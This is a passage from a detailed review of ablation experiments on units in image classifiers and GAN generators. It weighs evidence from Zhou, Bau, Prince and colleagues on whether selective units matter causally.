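Suppose a bed unit has an activity of 3 and a tree unit has an activity of 1. Ordinary ablation of the bed unit leaves activities of 0 and 1. To ablate a rotated direction instead, we first rotate the activities by 45 degrees, which gives one coordinate proportional to their sum and another proportional to their difference. Setting the difference coordinate to zero and rotating back gives activities of 2 and 2, which preserves the total but removes the information about which unit was more active.

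They did this for every new coordinate and recorded the largest class drop each time. They then sorted the results from largest to smallest and compared this curve with the one for ordinary units. Removing units caused larger class drops than removing random directions, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last block of layers in ResNet18. Removing units also did slightly more overall damage, but the gap was so small that they magnified those plots 1,000 times to make it visible.

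This is a good answer to the basic worry about taking a maximum. Both curves record the worst of the same 365 classes on the same images, so choosing the worst inflates both. A rotation leaves the sum of the squared activities unchanged, so on average a removal takes away the same amount of squared activity in both cases. If the large class drops came only from choosing the worst of 365 results after a disturbance of a given size, the two curves should be similar.

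The control doesn't fully remove the effect of chance, because the inflation depends on how many images flip. Some units are much more active than others, while random blends of 256 units will have more similar activity levels. Removing a very active unit could therefore flip more images and cause a larger drop by chance than removing any of the blends. This could raise the top of the units' curve even if the units were no more specialized than the blends, though it probably could not account for the waterfall unit.

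Zero is also a natural "off" value for a ReLU unit, which is often at zero, but not for a blend of such units with positive and negative weights. Setting the blend to zero may disturb the network in ways that have little to do with lost information. This would tend to make the random removals look more damaging, so it should bias the comparison against the result that Zhou and colleagues found.

Comparing two curves also can't show whether an 11-point drop for a single unit is real. For the layer as a whole, one could take the share of units whose ablation lowers some class's accuracy by 10 points and subtract the share of random directions that do the same, but Zhou and colleagues don't give that share as a number. For a single unit, one could find the worst-hit class on half of the validation images and then measure its drop on the other half. Choosing the worst class would not inflate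 the second measurement.

### Dropout and batch normalization

How much a network relies on single units for particular classes depends on how it was trained. Zhou and colleagues compared plain AlexNet with two variants, one of which had batch normalization in all five convolutional layers. That variant reached similar accuracy, but in every convolutional layer, removing a single unit did less damage to the worst-hit class than it did in plain AlexNet.

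The other variant was trained with channel dropout in conv5, which switched off a random half of the layer's units for each batch of images. The largest class drops became much smaller for all units in the layer. Far fewer units matched a recognisable concept, and accuracy was 2% lower. In conv4, the layer below, the largest class drops increased, which Zhou and colleagues describe as compensation.

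The effect of dropout makes sense because dropout in effect trains a network to withstand ablation. If the only bed unit is missing half of the time, the network will misclassify many bedrooms during training unless other units also carry information about beds. Training then spreads that information over the layer, so removing one unit lowers accuracy only slightly. The small class drops in this variant are therefore not evidence that conv5 has stopped using information about beds.

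Batch normalization may help explain why studies find such different effects. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues mostly used it, while the AlexNet with the bed and waterfall units did not. It can't be the whole explanation, since ResNets normally include batch normalization, and ablating single units in ResNet18 still hurt accuracy on particular classes more than ablating random directions did.

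These results also mean that a network can classify scenes without strongly specialized units. Leavitt and Morcos later reached a similar conclusion about object classes by penalizing class selectivity during training. In a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on test accuracy. Zhou and colleagues show that a particular trained AlexNet depends on its bed unit to recognize many bedrooms, but not that a network needs such a unit to do so.

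### Repetitions and criticism

Kanda and colleagues found that deleting a selective unit hurts its own category and helps the others. Their result is an independent check that could not be inflated by choosing the worst-hit class, because they identified each unit's category from its responses to images before looking at the damage. The pattern also held for 621 units in VGG-19. The team had picked units whose deletion improved the network overall, which should make damage to any category harder to find.

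This is good evidence that selective units specifically help their own category, but not that they help much. In AlexNet, the median increase in loss on the unit's own category was under 0.02%. This contrasts sharply with a 23-point drop in accuracy, but the two studies differ. Kanda and colleagues deleted units from a much larger layer, excluded the selective units that the network as a whole relied on, and tested the network only on images it handled well. A small change in its scores would rarely make it misclassify one of those images.

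Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, used nearly the same design as Zhou and colleagues while testing a method that labels units automatically. The method finds the parts of images that most activate a unit, then uses an image-and-text model to choose the best description from a list written by a language model. They then removed single units from the last convolutional layer of two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Removing a unit labeled "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado" reduced accuracy on the guacamole class by 84%.

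A drop of this size is much larger than chance could produce, even with 50 images per class. Zhao and colleagues also plot the largest class drop for the 256 most damaging units in each network. These plots are harder to interpret because they describe no comparison with random directions or any other control, and on ImageNet a drop of 10 points or more could easily be noise.

Removing a unit at the end of a ResNet can have such specific effects because each class weights the final feature maps separately. The network averages each map over the image, and each class's score is a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. Removing a map therefore lowers each class's score by the map's average multiplied by that class's weight. If the weight is large for guacamole and close to zero for most other classes, guacamole loses much of its score and most other scores barely change. AlexNet has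 two more hidden layers between conv5 and its output, so removing a conv5 unit affects the class scores less directly.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found a comparable pattern with groups of neurons in a general-purpose audio model. It identified 26 neurons that were specific to both classical music and jazz. Switching them off affected the model's recognition of particular genres more clearly than switching off random neurons did. Accuracy on country and pop improved, which resembles the small gains that Zhou and colleagues saw in some classes.

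Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, accept that removing the most selective units tends to hurt the corresponding categories more than others, but they deny that this makes the units object detectors. Their main example is a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, fc6, which has a selectivity index of 0.92 for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that excite it most, 59 show Monarchs. But the set contains 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all. At the activation threshold that best separates Monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above it show something else.

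The last figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because Monarchs are very rare in the set of 721,536 images. Even a unit that responded to every Monarch and only 1% of the other images would respond to about 7,200 non-Monarchs, which would make up 85% of the images that activated it. The many Monarchs that produce little or no activity are better evidence against the unit being a Monarch detector. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

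The same could be true of the bed unit, since Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with the nine images that activate it most, and a unit's top images can be unrepresentative of its other responses. The loss of accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms is independent evidence that the unit has something to do with beds, but the loss would look much the same if the unit responded to pillows or folded blankets.

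## Removing groups of units from image classifiers

Removing a single important unit can have little effect if redundant units compensate for it, so several teams have removed units in groups. The conclusions their results can support depend on how they chose the group.

One way to choose a group of units is by the effect of removing them. The experimenter removes each unit on its own, sees which removals most hurt the network's performance on a class, and then removes those units together. Zhou and colleagues searched for damaging groups in roughly this way in AlexNet, the network with the bed unit. This kind of experiment shows how few units a class depends on. But removing units chosen this way will naturally do damage, so the damage is not evidence about selectivity unless someone also checks what the units respond to.

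The other way is to choose units only by how selectively they respond to images, then remove them and measure the damage. The chosen units could turn out not to matter, so only this design directly tests the claim by Morcos and colleagues that selectivity is a poor guide to importance.

### Units chosen for their effect on a class

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on that class. Then they removed whole groups of units.

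For the class "ski resort", the four top-ranked units match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing groups of units had these effects:

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

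The result for ski resorts is typical. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 top-ranked units for each class, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. When they removed the other 492 units instead, it fell by only 3.6 points on average. Removing some of the lowest-ranked units could improve accuracy on a class.

They ranked the units on training images (the data set has about 5,000 per class) and measured the damage on 100 held-out images per class. A unit that ranked at the top by luck would not inflate the measured damage. Zhou and colleagues do not describe such a split for their group removals, so the VGG-16 figures are more trustworthy on this point.

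### What the ski resort scores mean

In the balanced two-way test for ski resorts, each score is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognizes and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects.

This makes the drops look smaller than they are. Suppose an image counts as classified "ski resort" only when that is the network's top choice among the 365 classes. The intact network misclassifies 46.7% of the 36,500 held-out images, which is about 17,000 errors, or an average of 47 per class. It would therefore mislabel about 47 of the 36,400 images of other scenes as ski resorts, so it correctly rejects close to 100% of them. A balanced score of 81.4% then means that it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts, since (63 + 100) / 2 is about 81.4. By the same reasoning, it recognizes about 28% without the top 4 units and about 7% without the top 20.

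The loss of 0.7 points over all classes amounts to 256 images, give or take 40 for rounding. Ski resorts account for about 56 of them, so most of the net loss fell on the other 364 classes. That loss was probably uneven, because a unit that responds to snow should also matter for other snowy scenes. If it was spread evenly, the loss in each class was very small.

The 77.7% score with only the top 20 units left is harder to interpret. With 492 units silenced, the network's answers change on nearly every kind of scene, and its rejection rate may no longer be close to 100%. For example, a network that recognized 80% of ski resorts but also called a quarter of all other scenes ski resorts would score (80 + 75) / 2 = 77.5%. It would wrongly label about 9,100 images as ski resorts and correctly label 80. The published score combines the two rates, so it doesn't rule this out. The 20 units carry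 information that separates ski resorts from most other scenes, but the score doesn't show that the network still recognizes ski resorts as reliably as before.

### Would unspecialized units give the same result?

Removing the top 20 of 512 units can do great damage even in a layer where no unit has a special role, so the damage alone does not show that a class depends on a few specialized units.

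Suppose the network's evidence for "ski resort" is the sum of random contributions from all 512 units. The contributions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so almost half of them are negative. The total is about 512 × 0.1 = 51. The 20 largest contributions average about 2.26 each, so keeping only those units leaves 45 and removing them leaves 6. If the contributions to different classes are independent, removing the same 20 units lowers the total for any other class by only 20 × 0.1 = 2 on average.

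This imaginary layer reproduces the main pattern in the table. Removing a class's top 20 units makes accuracy on that class collapse but barely affects the other classes, while keeping only those units preserves most of the class's original accuracy. Choosing the largest of many varied contributions is enough to produce this pattern. VGG-16 has three more layers after the one Bau and colleagues studied, so its units' contributions don't simply add up like this, but the same concern applies.

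It would help to compare these results with the effect of removing random blends of units, but the article reports no such comparison. This would mean rotating the layer's activity, ranking the 512 resulting blends by their effect on each class, removing the top 20, and seeing whether accuracy falls as far. In other networks, Zhou and colleagues found that removing single units damaged particular classes more than removing random blends did. It would be surprising if groups in VGG-16 behaved in the opposite way, but it is unknown how much less concentrated the effects of blends would be.

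The better evidence for specialized units is that the important units respond to relevant features. The top units for recognizing ski resorts match snow and mountains, and nothing in the imaginary layer would produce that match.

### Interpretable units and the classes they serve

Bau and colleagues compared how well each unit in the layer matched a concept, as measured by IoU, with the number of classes for which it ranked among the four most important units. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average unit ranked in the top four for about three classes. Units that were important to more classes matched a concept better, and those important to one class or none were less interpretable.

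This fits Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that units aligned with a concept each contribute to many classes. Ranking units by class selectivity would probably place such units low, even though several classes depend on them.

However, the count is based only on how a unit ranks among the others and doesn't measure how much damage its removal does. For a class that no single unit affects much, removing any one of the top four may cause only one or two more images to be misclassified. Bau and colleagues also found that the units important to a class mostly correlate positively with it, so they tend to be active when the class is present.

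They conclude that the object detection in this layer "is not spurious". That seems right for the layer as a whole, because units that match objects well tend to be important for more classes, and the objects make sense for the classes in the examples. But the link between IoU and the number of classes is only a correlation. Nobody removed the units with the highest IoU scores in this classifier and compared the damage with that from removing equally active units that match nothing.

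### Important units under attack

An adversarial attack changes an image too slightly for people to see but causes a classifier to misclassify it. Bau and colleagues used a method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for such a change by optimization. In their example, the attack makes the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom.

The researchers compared the units' peak activity before and after the attack. It fell in the snow, mountain, house and tree units. It rose in units that detect beds, people's heads and sofas, in places where the image contained none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked images with various target classes, the units that changed most were those ranked in the removal experiments as most important to the original class or the target class.

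This is a useful check because the attack uses no information about the ranking and searches only for a change in the image that produces the wrong answer. Still, we should expect some agreement, because if a few units strongly influence the score for "bedroom", a search for the smallest image change that raises that score will tend to affect those units.

The comparison also doesn't prove that the attack works through these units, since many other units change slightly too. To test that, one could hold the important units at their original values while the network processes the attacked image. If the network then classified the image as "ski resort" again, the changes in those units would have been necessary for the attack to succeed.

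### Separate units for faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) looked for filters specialized for whole tasks instead of single classes. They trained one network both to identify people from their faces and to categorize objects, then ranked its filters by how much removing them hurt performance on each task.

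Removing the filters that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing the filters that mattered most for objects did the reverse. The network's design did not assign separate filters to the two tasks. Dobs and colleagues found a similar separation for other visual categories, to varying degrees.

The face filters were chosen for their effect on face recognition, so it is unsurprising that removing them damaged it. Object recognition suffered much less, which is more informative. If both tasks had depended on the same filters, either removal would have damaged both. This is good evidence that the network uses largely different filters for the two tasks, but it doesn't show that one could have found the face filters by looking for units that respond to faces.

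### Units chosen for their selectivity

The experiments by Amjad and colleagues and by Ranadive and colleagues, described earlier, belong to the second kind. Both groups removed units in order of class selectivity, and in some layers this did more damage than random removal. Researchers often train a simple classifier to read information out of a layer's activity. Hayne and colleagues explain that these classifiers identify highly selective units as the most important, but only removing the units tests whether the network relies on them.

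The results are clearer for units selective for simple features. Ukita also removed groups of units and found that removing orientation-selective ones did more damage than removing others. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the same study found that orientation selectivity correlated with how well convolutional networks generalized.

Leavitt and Morcos caution that an edge's orientation is a far less abstract feature than a class. This may explain why selectivity for orientation looked important when selectivity for class did not. Photographs of almost anything contain edges, so losing a unit that detects them can hurt many classes at once and noticeably lower overall accuracy.

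### Face, body, scene and word units

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, ran the most thorough test with more abstract categories. Their question came from neuroscience. Regions of the human visual cortex respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and damage to some of these regions can cause specific problems with recognition. Prince and colleagues asked whether a network trained without category labels would develop similarly selective units, and whether it would depend on them.

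They trained an AlexNet on the ImageNet photographs using Barlow Twins. The network processes two distorted versions of each photograph. Training pushes its outputs for the two versions to be similar and the different numbers in the output to carry different information. Training doesn't use labels such as "dog" or "truck".

To find selective units, Prince and colleagues used a set of images that neuroscientists use to locate category-selective brain regions. The set has 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words, plus 144 scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five types, after a correction for the large number of tests. They found body, scene and word units in the same way.

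In this study, a unit in a convolutional layer is a single position in a feature map, whereas the other studies count the whole map as one unit. Removing a face unit therefore turns off a filter at one place in the image but leaves it working elsewhere.

The groups are also large. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of the 4,096 units, or about 1,460, were selective for one of the four categories. In deeper layers, selective units were more common and more strongly selective.

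Statistical significance alone is a weak standard for calling a unit selective. In the same layer of an untrained network with random weights, 14.6% of units passed the test. But their preferences were only about half as strong as those in the trained network and, unlike those, did not carry over to a second set of images.

### What removing them did

Because the network had learned no categories, Prince and colleagues first froze it and trained one extra layer to sort its final activity into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the five highest-scoring, averaged 61.5%.

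They then set all the face-selective units in all seven ReLU layers to zero at once and measured the change in accuracy on each ImageNet category. They did the same for body, scene and word units. ImageNet has no category for faces, bodies, scenes or words, so it was not obvious in advance which categories would lose accuracy.

| Units removed | Categories that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Dog breeds, and objects photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles |
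| Body-selective | Animals and articles of clothing |
| Scene-selective | Places and large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects, and objects such as padlocks, wallets and dust jackets |

Removing face units lowered top-5 accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten categories it affected most. Removing scene units instead raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points.

Prince and colleagues used half of the validation images to find the worst-hit categories and the other half to measure the loss, so that picking the worst results would not exaggerate it. A drop of 53 points averaged over ten categories is far too large to be noise in the second half.

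They also compared all 1,000 changes in accuracy between each pair of removals. The average correlation was 0.02, and for face and scene units it was −0.21. In the single-unit studies, the worst-hit classes might simply have been ones that any damage would hurt. If that were the main explanation here, the four removals would have hurt much the same classes, and the correlations would have been clearly positive.

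### Activity as a guide to damage

Prince and colleagues could also predict which of the 1,000 categories would lose more accuracy by measuring how strongly each one activated a group before they removed it. Categories that activated the group more strongly tended to lose more accuracy. The correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57 over the four groups, so activation accounts for about a third of the variation in accuracy loss between categories.

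Part of this relationship follows from how removal works. Setting a unit to zero has no effect on an image where its activity is already zero, and the effect grows with its activity. Removing a group therefore can't reduce accuracy much on a category that barely activates it. This explains why a removal affects some categories more than others, but not why the effect is harmful, since removing a signal can also improve accuracy.

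The result held under several variations. When Prince and colleagues instead defined face units as those at least twice as active on faces as on any other type of image, the correlation was −0.61. It was −0.60 when they removed face units from only one late layer, and −0.54 when they removed only the 1% of units in each layer that were most selective for faces. The last figure suggests that even a small group of very selective units affects much the same categories. But the losses could be much smaller, because the correlation reflects only how the damage is distributed across categories.

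In another test, they silenced face units in only the first five ReLU layers. Activity in the sixth layer then fell much more for faces than for the other types of image. The face units in later layers thus depend on those in earlier ones, so removing all of them at once partly removes the same signal several times.

### The control and its limits

As a control, Prince and colleagues removed random groups with the same number of units in each layer as the selective groups. The damage no longer varied meaningfully between categories, and the correlation between activity and damage fell to nearly zero. The category-specific losses therefore did not result from the number of units removed.

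But the face units differ from the random units in this control in two ways, because they are selective and they also resemble each other. In a random group, some units prefer faces, others prefer scenes and many prefer neither, so their effects on particular categories will tend to cancel out. Prince and colleagues rightly conclude that specific damage requires removing a group of similarly tuned units, but the control doesn't show whether those units also need to be highly selective. It would be useful to compare the face units with a group of units that share a weak preference and have the same average activity as the face units, since Hayne and colleagues' results suggest that activity matters as well as selectivity.

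Prince and colleagues trained the extra layer with a penalty that pushed most of its weights close to zero, so each category depended on relatively few units. This should make specific damage more likely, but they report that all the results also hold with an ordinary layer trained without the penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The names of the groups also need some care. A "word-selective" unit responds more to words than to the five other types of image in one test set, which contains no insects. Removing these units hurt the recognition of insect categories, so some of them may respond to thin lines of any kind. Prince and colleagues consider a related possibility, that early experience with thin-lined objects such as insects prepares a visual system for letters. They also note that ImageNet contains few letters and words, which may be why insect categories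 were the most affected. Removing face units hurt dog breeds among the most, so recognizing many dogs depends on units that respond more to human faces than to the other test images. These units could be responding to some feature that human and dog faces share.

Morcos and colleagues compared many units to test whether removing the more selective ones caused more damage overall, whereas Prince and colleagues removed groups of selective units to test which categories each removal would damage. A group's preferences can predict which categories will be damaged even if removing selective units does no more damage in total than removing unselective ones. Prince and colleagues' result is strong evidence that groups of selective units have specific roles, but it provides little evidence about whether any single unit is important.

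### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) compares a ResNet trained only on images with CLIP, which was trained on images and text. Both have units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, and in both the proportion of these units rises in deeper layers. CLIP has more of them, but they are less selective. If selectivity is a good guide to importance, removing an average selective unit from CLIP should do damage that is less specific to the unit's category than removing one from the ResNet. This would be a useful test, because researchers could use the same categories and the same method of finding units for both networks.

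Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, identified face- and scene-selective units in self-supervised networks and compared them with the corresponding regions of the human brain. The units reproduced most of the response patterns tested, including preferences related to curvature, an object's real size and whether it is a living thing. This makes it less likely that such units are an accident of one network or one set of test images. However, a close match in what the units and brain regions respond to doesn't establish that a network uses the units as the brain uses those regions.

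Lado (2025) uses both ways of choosing units. In a VGG-16 trained on two tasks, Lado identifies face-selective units by several selectivity measures and by removing units, and calculates how closely the measures agree within each layer. This comparison matters for the whole dispute because the set of "selective units" may differ from one measure to another. Two studies could then remove selective units from the same network, get different results, and both be right about the units they removed.

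## Removing object units from an image generator

An experimenter who removes units from an image generator can see which objects disappear from its pictures, whereas the damage from removing units in a classifier shows up as wrong answers.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, 2025). The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator can make any number of new images.

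The best-known experiments use Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens, without labels for the objects in them. The church generator passes 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers to produce a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed tree units from this generator's layer4, which has 512 units. Each unit outputs an 8 by 8 grid of numbers, so each number corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the picture.

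Layer4 runs before the generator's later layers produce the image, so a tree unit in layer4 can't be detecting trees. If its activity matches where trees appear, either the unit helps to cause the trees or something earlier in the network drives both.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues point out that a layer's output must contain all the information about the objects in the picture, since the later layers produce the picture from it. They wanted to know how the layer encodes that information, and in particular whether a tree in the picture depends mainly on a few units.

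### Finding and removing the units

The first step is to generate many images and run them through a separate segmentation network, trained on labelled photographs. This network classifies each pixel as part of a tree, a building, a window and so on. It covers 336 object classes, as well as some parts and materials.

Every unit is then scored against every object by IoU, using the program's labels instead of human ones. In a dining room generator, one unit matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differ in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and one layer of a living room generator has 65 units that match sofas.

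Most of the units that match objects are in the middle of the network. In the living room generator, almost no units in the first convolutional layer match an object. Many do in layers 4 to 7, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly match edges, materials and colours. But in classifiers, object units are most common in the last convolutional layers.

To test a set of units, Bau and colleagues ablate them and run the later layers to produce a picture. They keep the random numbers the same so that they can compare each altered picture with its original. They then run the segmentation program again and count how many of the object's pixels have disappeared.

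### The average causal effect

Removal tests only whether the units are needed. Bau and colleagues therefore define a measure that also includes the opposite intervention, in which they force the units to a high value. For a set of units and an object *c*, the average causal effect is

effect = E[*s*(image with the units on)] − E[*s*(image with the units off)]

Here *s* is 1 where the segmentation program finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over images and places. They divide the result by the object's normal frequency to compare rare objects with common ones.

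Suppose trees normally cover 12% of the pixels, but cover 18% when a set of units is forced on and 6% when it is forced off. The set's average causal effect is (18 − 6) / 12 = 1. A second set might also raise tree coverage to 18% when on, but leave it at 12% when off. Its effect is (18 − 12) / 12 = 0.5, even though removing it doesn't change tree coverage. A high average causal effect therefore doesn't guarantee that the object depends on the units. For the removal results below, the relevant figure is the share of the object's pixels lost, which is 50% for the first set and zero for the second.

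The measure can be used to search for the best set of units, but there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues avoid trying them all by giving each unit a weight α between 0 and 1, which says how strongly to intervene on it. If the unit's natural activity is *r* and its high value is *k*, the two interventions are

off: (1 − α) × *r*

on: α × *k* + (1 − α) × *r*

With α = 0.5, *r* = 2 and *k* = 6, the unit goes to 1 when partly off and to 4 when partly on. The value *k* is the unit's average activity at places where the object is present. Because the weights vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust all 512 of them together, a small step at a time, to minimize

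−effect(α) + λ‖α‖₂

The second term penalizes the overall size of the weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without the penalty, the search would tend to include every helpful unit. At the end, the researchers keep the 20 units with the largest weights and ignore the others.

Doors are rare in church pictures, and most places in the sky or on grass don't help identify the units that produce doors. To make the search practical, half of the training locations are places where the object is already present, and the other half are places where it would appear if every unit were set to its high value. Starting from the IoU scores also helps, with the best-matching unit given a weight of 1 and the others weighted in proportion to their scores.

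### Choosing by match or by effect

In the church generator, Bau and colleagues removed larger and larger sets of tree units, chosen either by this search or by IoU. Removing the units chosen by the search eliminated more trees than removing the same number of units with the best IoU scores. One reason may be that IoU is computed for each unit separately, whereas the search adjusts the units together. Twenty units that all match trees well may largely duplicate one another, so removing a set that covers different kinds of tree could eliminate more trees.

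The difference between the two rankings matters for the dispute over selectivity. As with the classifiers, removing units can test whether selectivity reveals a unit's role only if the units were chosen by their activity. Ranking by IoU meets this condition, and the best-known result relies on that ranking.

### Trees

Bau and colleagues (2020) removed the 20 units in layer4 with the highest IoU for trees. Across 10,000 randomly generated church pictures, tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The remaining trees were fewer and smaller, while buildings and other objects stayed the same.

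The 20 units make up 3.9% of the layer. If every unit contributed equally to the trees and the contributions added up, removing 20 would erase about 3.9% of the tree pixels. The actual loss is almost 14 times as large. Contributions in a generator's layers don't add up this way, and removing 20 random units would have been a better comparison, but the article doesn't report one. Still, general damage to the network would probably have harmed the buildings too.

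The altered pictures also show things that were not visible before, such as walls and windows where a tree stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had computed parts of the building that the tree covered in the original picture.

Alternatively, the network may compute the hidden wall only after the tree units are removed. The removal happens in layer4, where the whole scene is still an 8 by 8 grid, and the many layers that follow could fill in the wall by continuing the building on either side. In that case, the original run of the network never computed the wall. One could test this by training a simple classifier to predict the hidden part of the building from layer4's normal activity, in pictures where a tree covers it. On either explanation, when the tree units are removed, the later layers replace the trees with something that suits the scene,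 rather than a blur or a hole.

Removing 20 tree units leaves almost half of the tree pixels. The church generator may have more than 20 tree units in layer4, and the remaining ones could still produce trees. Bau and colleagues found that the tree area kept shrinking as they removed larger sets of units, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Conference rooms

Some objects are much easier to remove than others. In a generator trained on conference rooms, Bau and colleagues used the search to find 20 units each for people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs, then measured the effect of removing each set on 1,000 images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared, while tables and chairs became smaller and less dense but rarely vanished.

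The same object can also be easy to remove from one kind of scene and hard to remove from another. Windows could be removed cleanly from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows only shrank or became fewer, and in others the generator drew something similar in their place, such as a painting.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when it is less optional in the scene. Some conference rooms have curtains, but nearly all have chairs. This makes sense because the discriminator could easily reject a picture of a conference room without chairs, so training strongly pushes the generator to draw them whatever random numbers it receives.

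A simpler possibility is that more units draw the objects that are hard to remove. Every removal in this comparison involved 20 units. If 25 units drew curtains and 80 drew chairs, removing 20 would erase most of the curtains and leave most of the chairs, regardless of how much choice the generator has about including each object. Removing progressively more chair units could distinguish the two explanations. If the chairs disappear while the rest of the room remains, the number of units was the main obstacle. If the generator keeps drawing chairs until the whole image degrades, chairs are probably tied to the representation of conference rooms throughout the network.

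### Units that produce flaws

GANs often produce flawed pictures, with unnatural textures or distorted objects. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images for which each unit in one layer was most active and marked 20 units whose images had obvious flaws. This took about ten minutes. They then removed all 20 units.

They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses an image classifier's internal activity to compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A lower score means the sets are more alike. They also showed people pairs of pictures and asked which looked more realistic.

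| | FID | Share of choices that preferred the altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flaw units removed | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units removed | 43.17 | 49.9% |

A short version of the paper, *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), gives different figures for the same kind of test. The FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 when random units were removed, and people preferred the repaired picture in 79.0% of cases. The FID fell by a similar proportion in both versions, 39% in the short one and 37% in the full paper.

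These scores come from 10,000 generated images chosen because they strongly activated the flaw units. An ordinary image has less to repair, so the average improvement across all the generator's output must be smaller. Bau and colleagues also write that the repaired generator beats the best GANs of the time, but scores from specially chosen images can't establish that.

The random units are a weaker control than they seem, because the experimenters chose pictures in which the flaw units were very active. The random units were probably at ordinary levels, so removing the flaw units took away a larger signal. But a larger disturbance would normally make pictures worse, so its size alone can't explain why the pictures improved.

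Morcos and colleagues suggested in 2018 that highly selective units might be harmful to a network. The flaw units fit that description in a way, since they are selective for visual flaws and removing them improves the output. A unit can thus be selective and causally important without being useful, which is easy to overlook if importance is measured only by how much performance drops when a unit is removed.

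Other results from the same study suggest the opposite about harm. Two changes to the training of Progressive GANs made the pictures more realistic. The first also increased the number of types of objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40%, and the second increased the number of matching units by 19%. The comparison covers only three generators. The segmentation program was also trained on real photographs, so it should work better on realistic pictures, and this alone may make a better generator appear to have more object units.

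### Sets of units and single units

All of these removals involved sets of about 20 units. Bau and colleagues looked for sets because, they write, objects tend to depend on more than one unit. Their results therefore show that small groups of selective units control objects, but are weaker evidence about whether any single unit does.

The clearest evidence about a single unit comes from a kitchen generator in the 2020 study, and it is mixed. Unit 314 in layer5 matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues took 800 pictures in which a window covers more than 5% of the image and 800 with no window, and tried to classify them using only the unit's peak activity. A threshold on that activity classified 78.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But in many pictures the generator drew a large window while unit 314 was inactive.

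In those pictures, unit 314's output was already at or near zero, so removing it could not have affected the window, which other units must have produced. The unit is therefore not necessary for windows in general, though it may still help to draw them in pictures where it is active. The article does not describe a test of removing unit 314 alone.

### Dependence on the segmentation program

The segmentation program is used both to choose the units and to measure the effect of removing them, so its mistakes can affect both steps. If it labels large bushes as trees, units that draw bushes will count as tree units, and removing bushes will count as removing trees. The program used in the 2020 study is far from perfect. Its average IoU is 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. These averages include many rare classes, and the program is probably more accurate on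 common ones such as trees and buildings.

Comparing the same pictures before and after a removal limits the harm from constant errors, but not from errors that change with the removal. If removing the tree units made the remaining trees look slightly odd, the program might stop recognizing them and count them as missing when a person would still see them. Bau and colleagues state that the altered pictures look about as realistic as the originals, which counts against this possibility, but they give no realism score for the tree experiment.

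Badly distorted images cause errors in the program that labels objects in the generator's output. In an older GAN trained on bedrooms, Bau and colleagues found units that apparently matched sky, ground and buildings, though the generator was not drawing any of these. The program had mislabeled distorted bedrooms, and most of these matches disappeared when the researchers excluded units that were most active on unrealistic images.

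They also compared the program's labels with human ones for the 512 units in one layer of a living room generator. People who looked at each unit's most activating images agreed on a word for 201 units. The program had a confident label for 154 of those, and most raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate. Some disagreements came from the images people were shown. One unit looked like a sofa unit in its top 20 images, but over 1,000 images it was more active on ceilings. The program also lacks labels for some things that units match, such as the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture.

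### Repetitions on other GANs

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) independently repeated the flaw experiment on three Progressive GANs in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*. They collected 1,000 flawed pictures from each generator and compared two ways of choosing units to remove.

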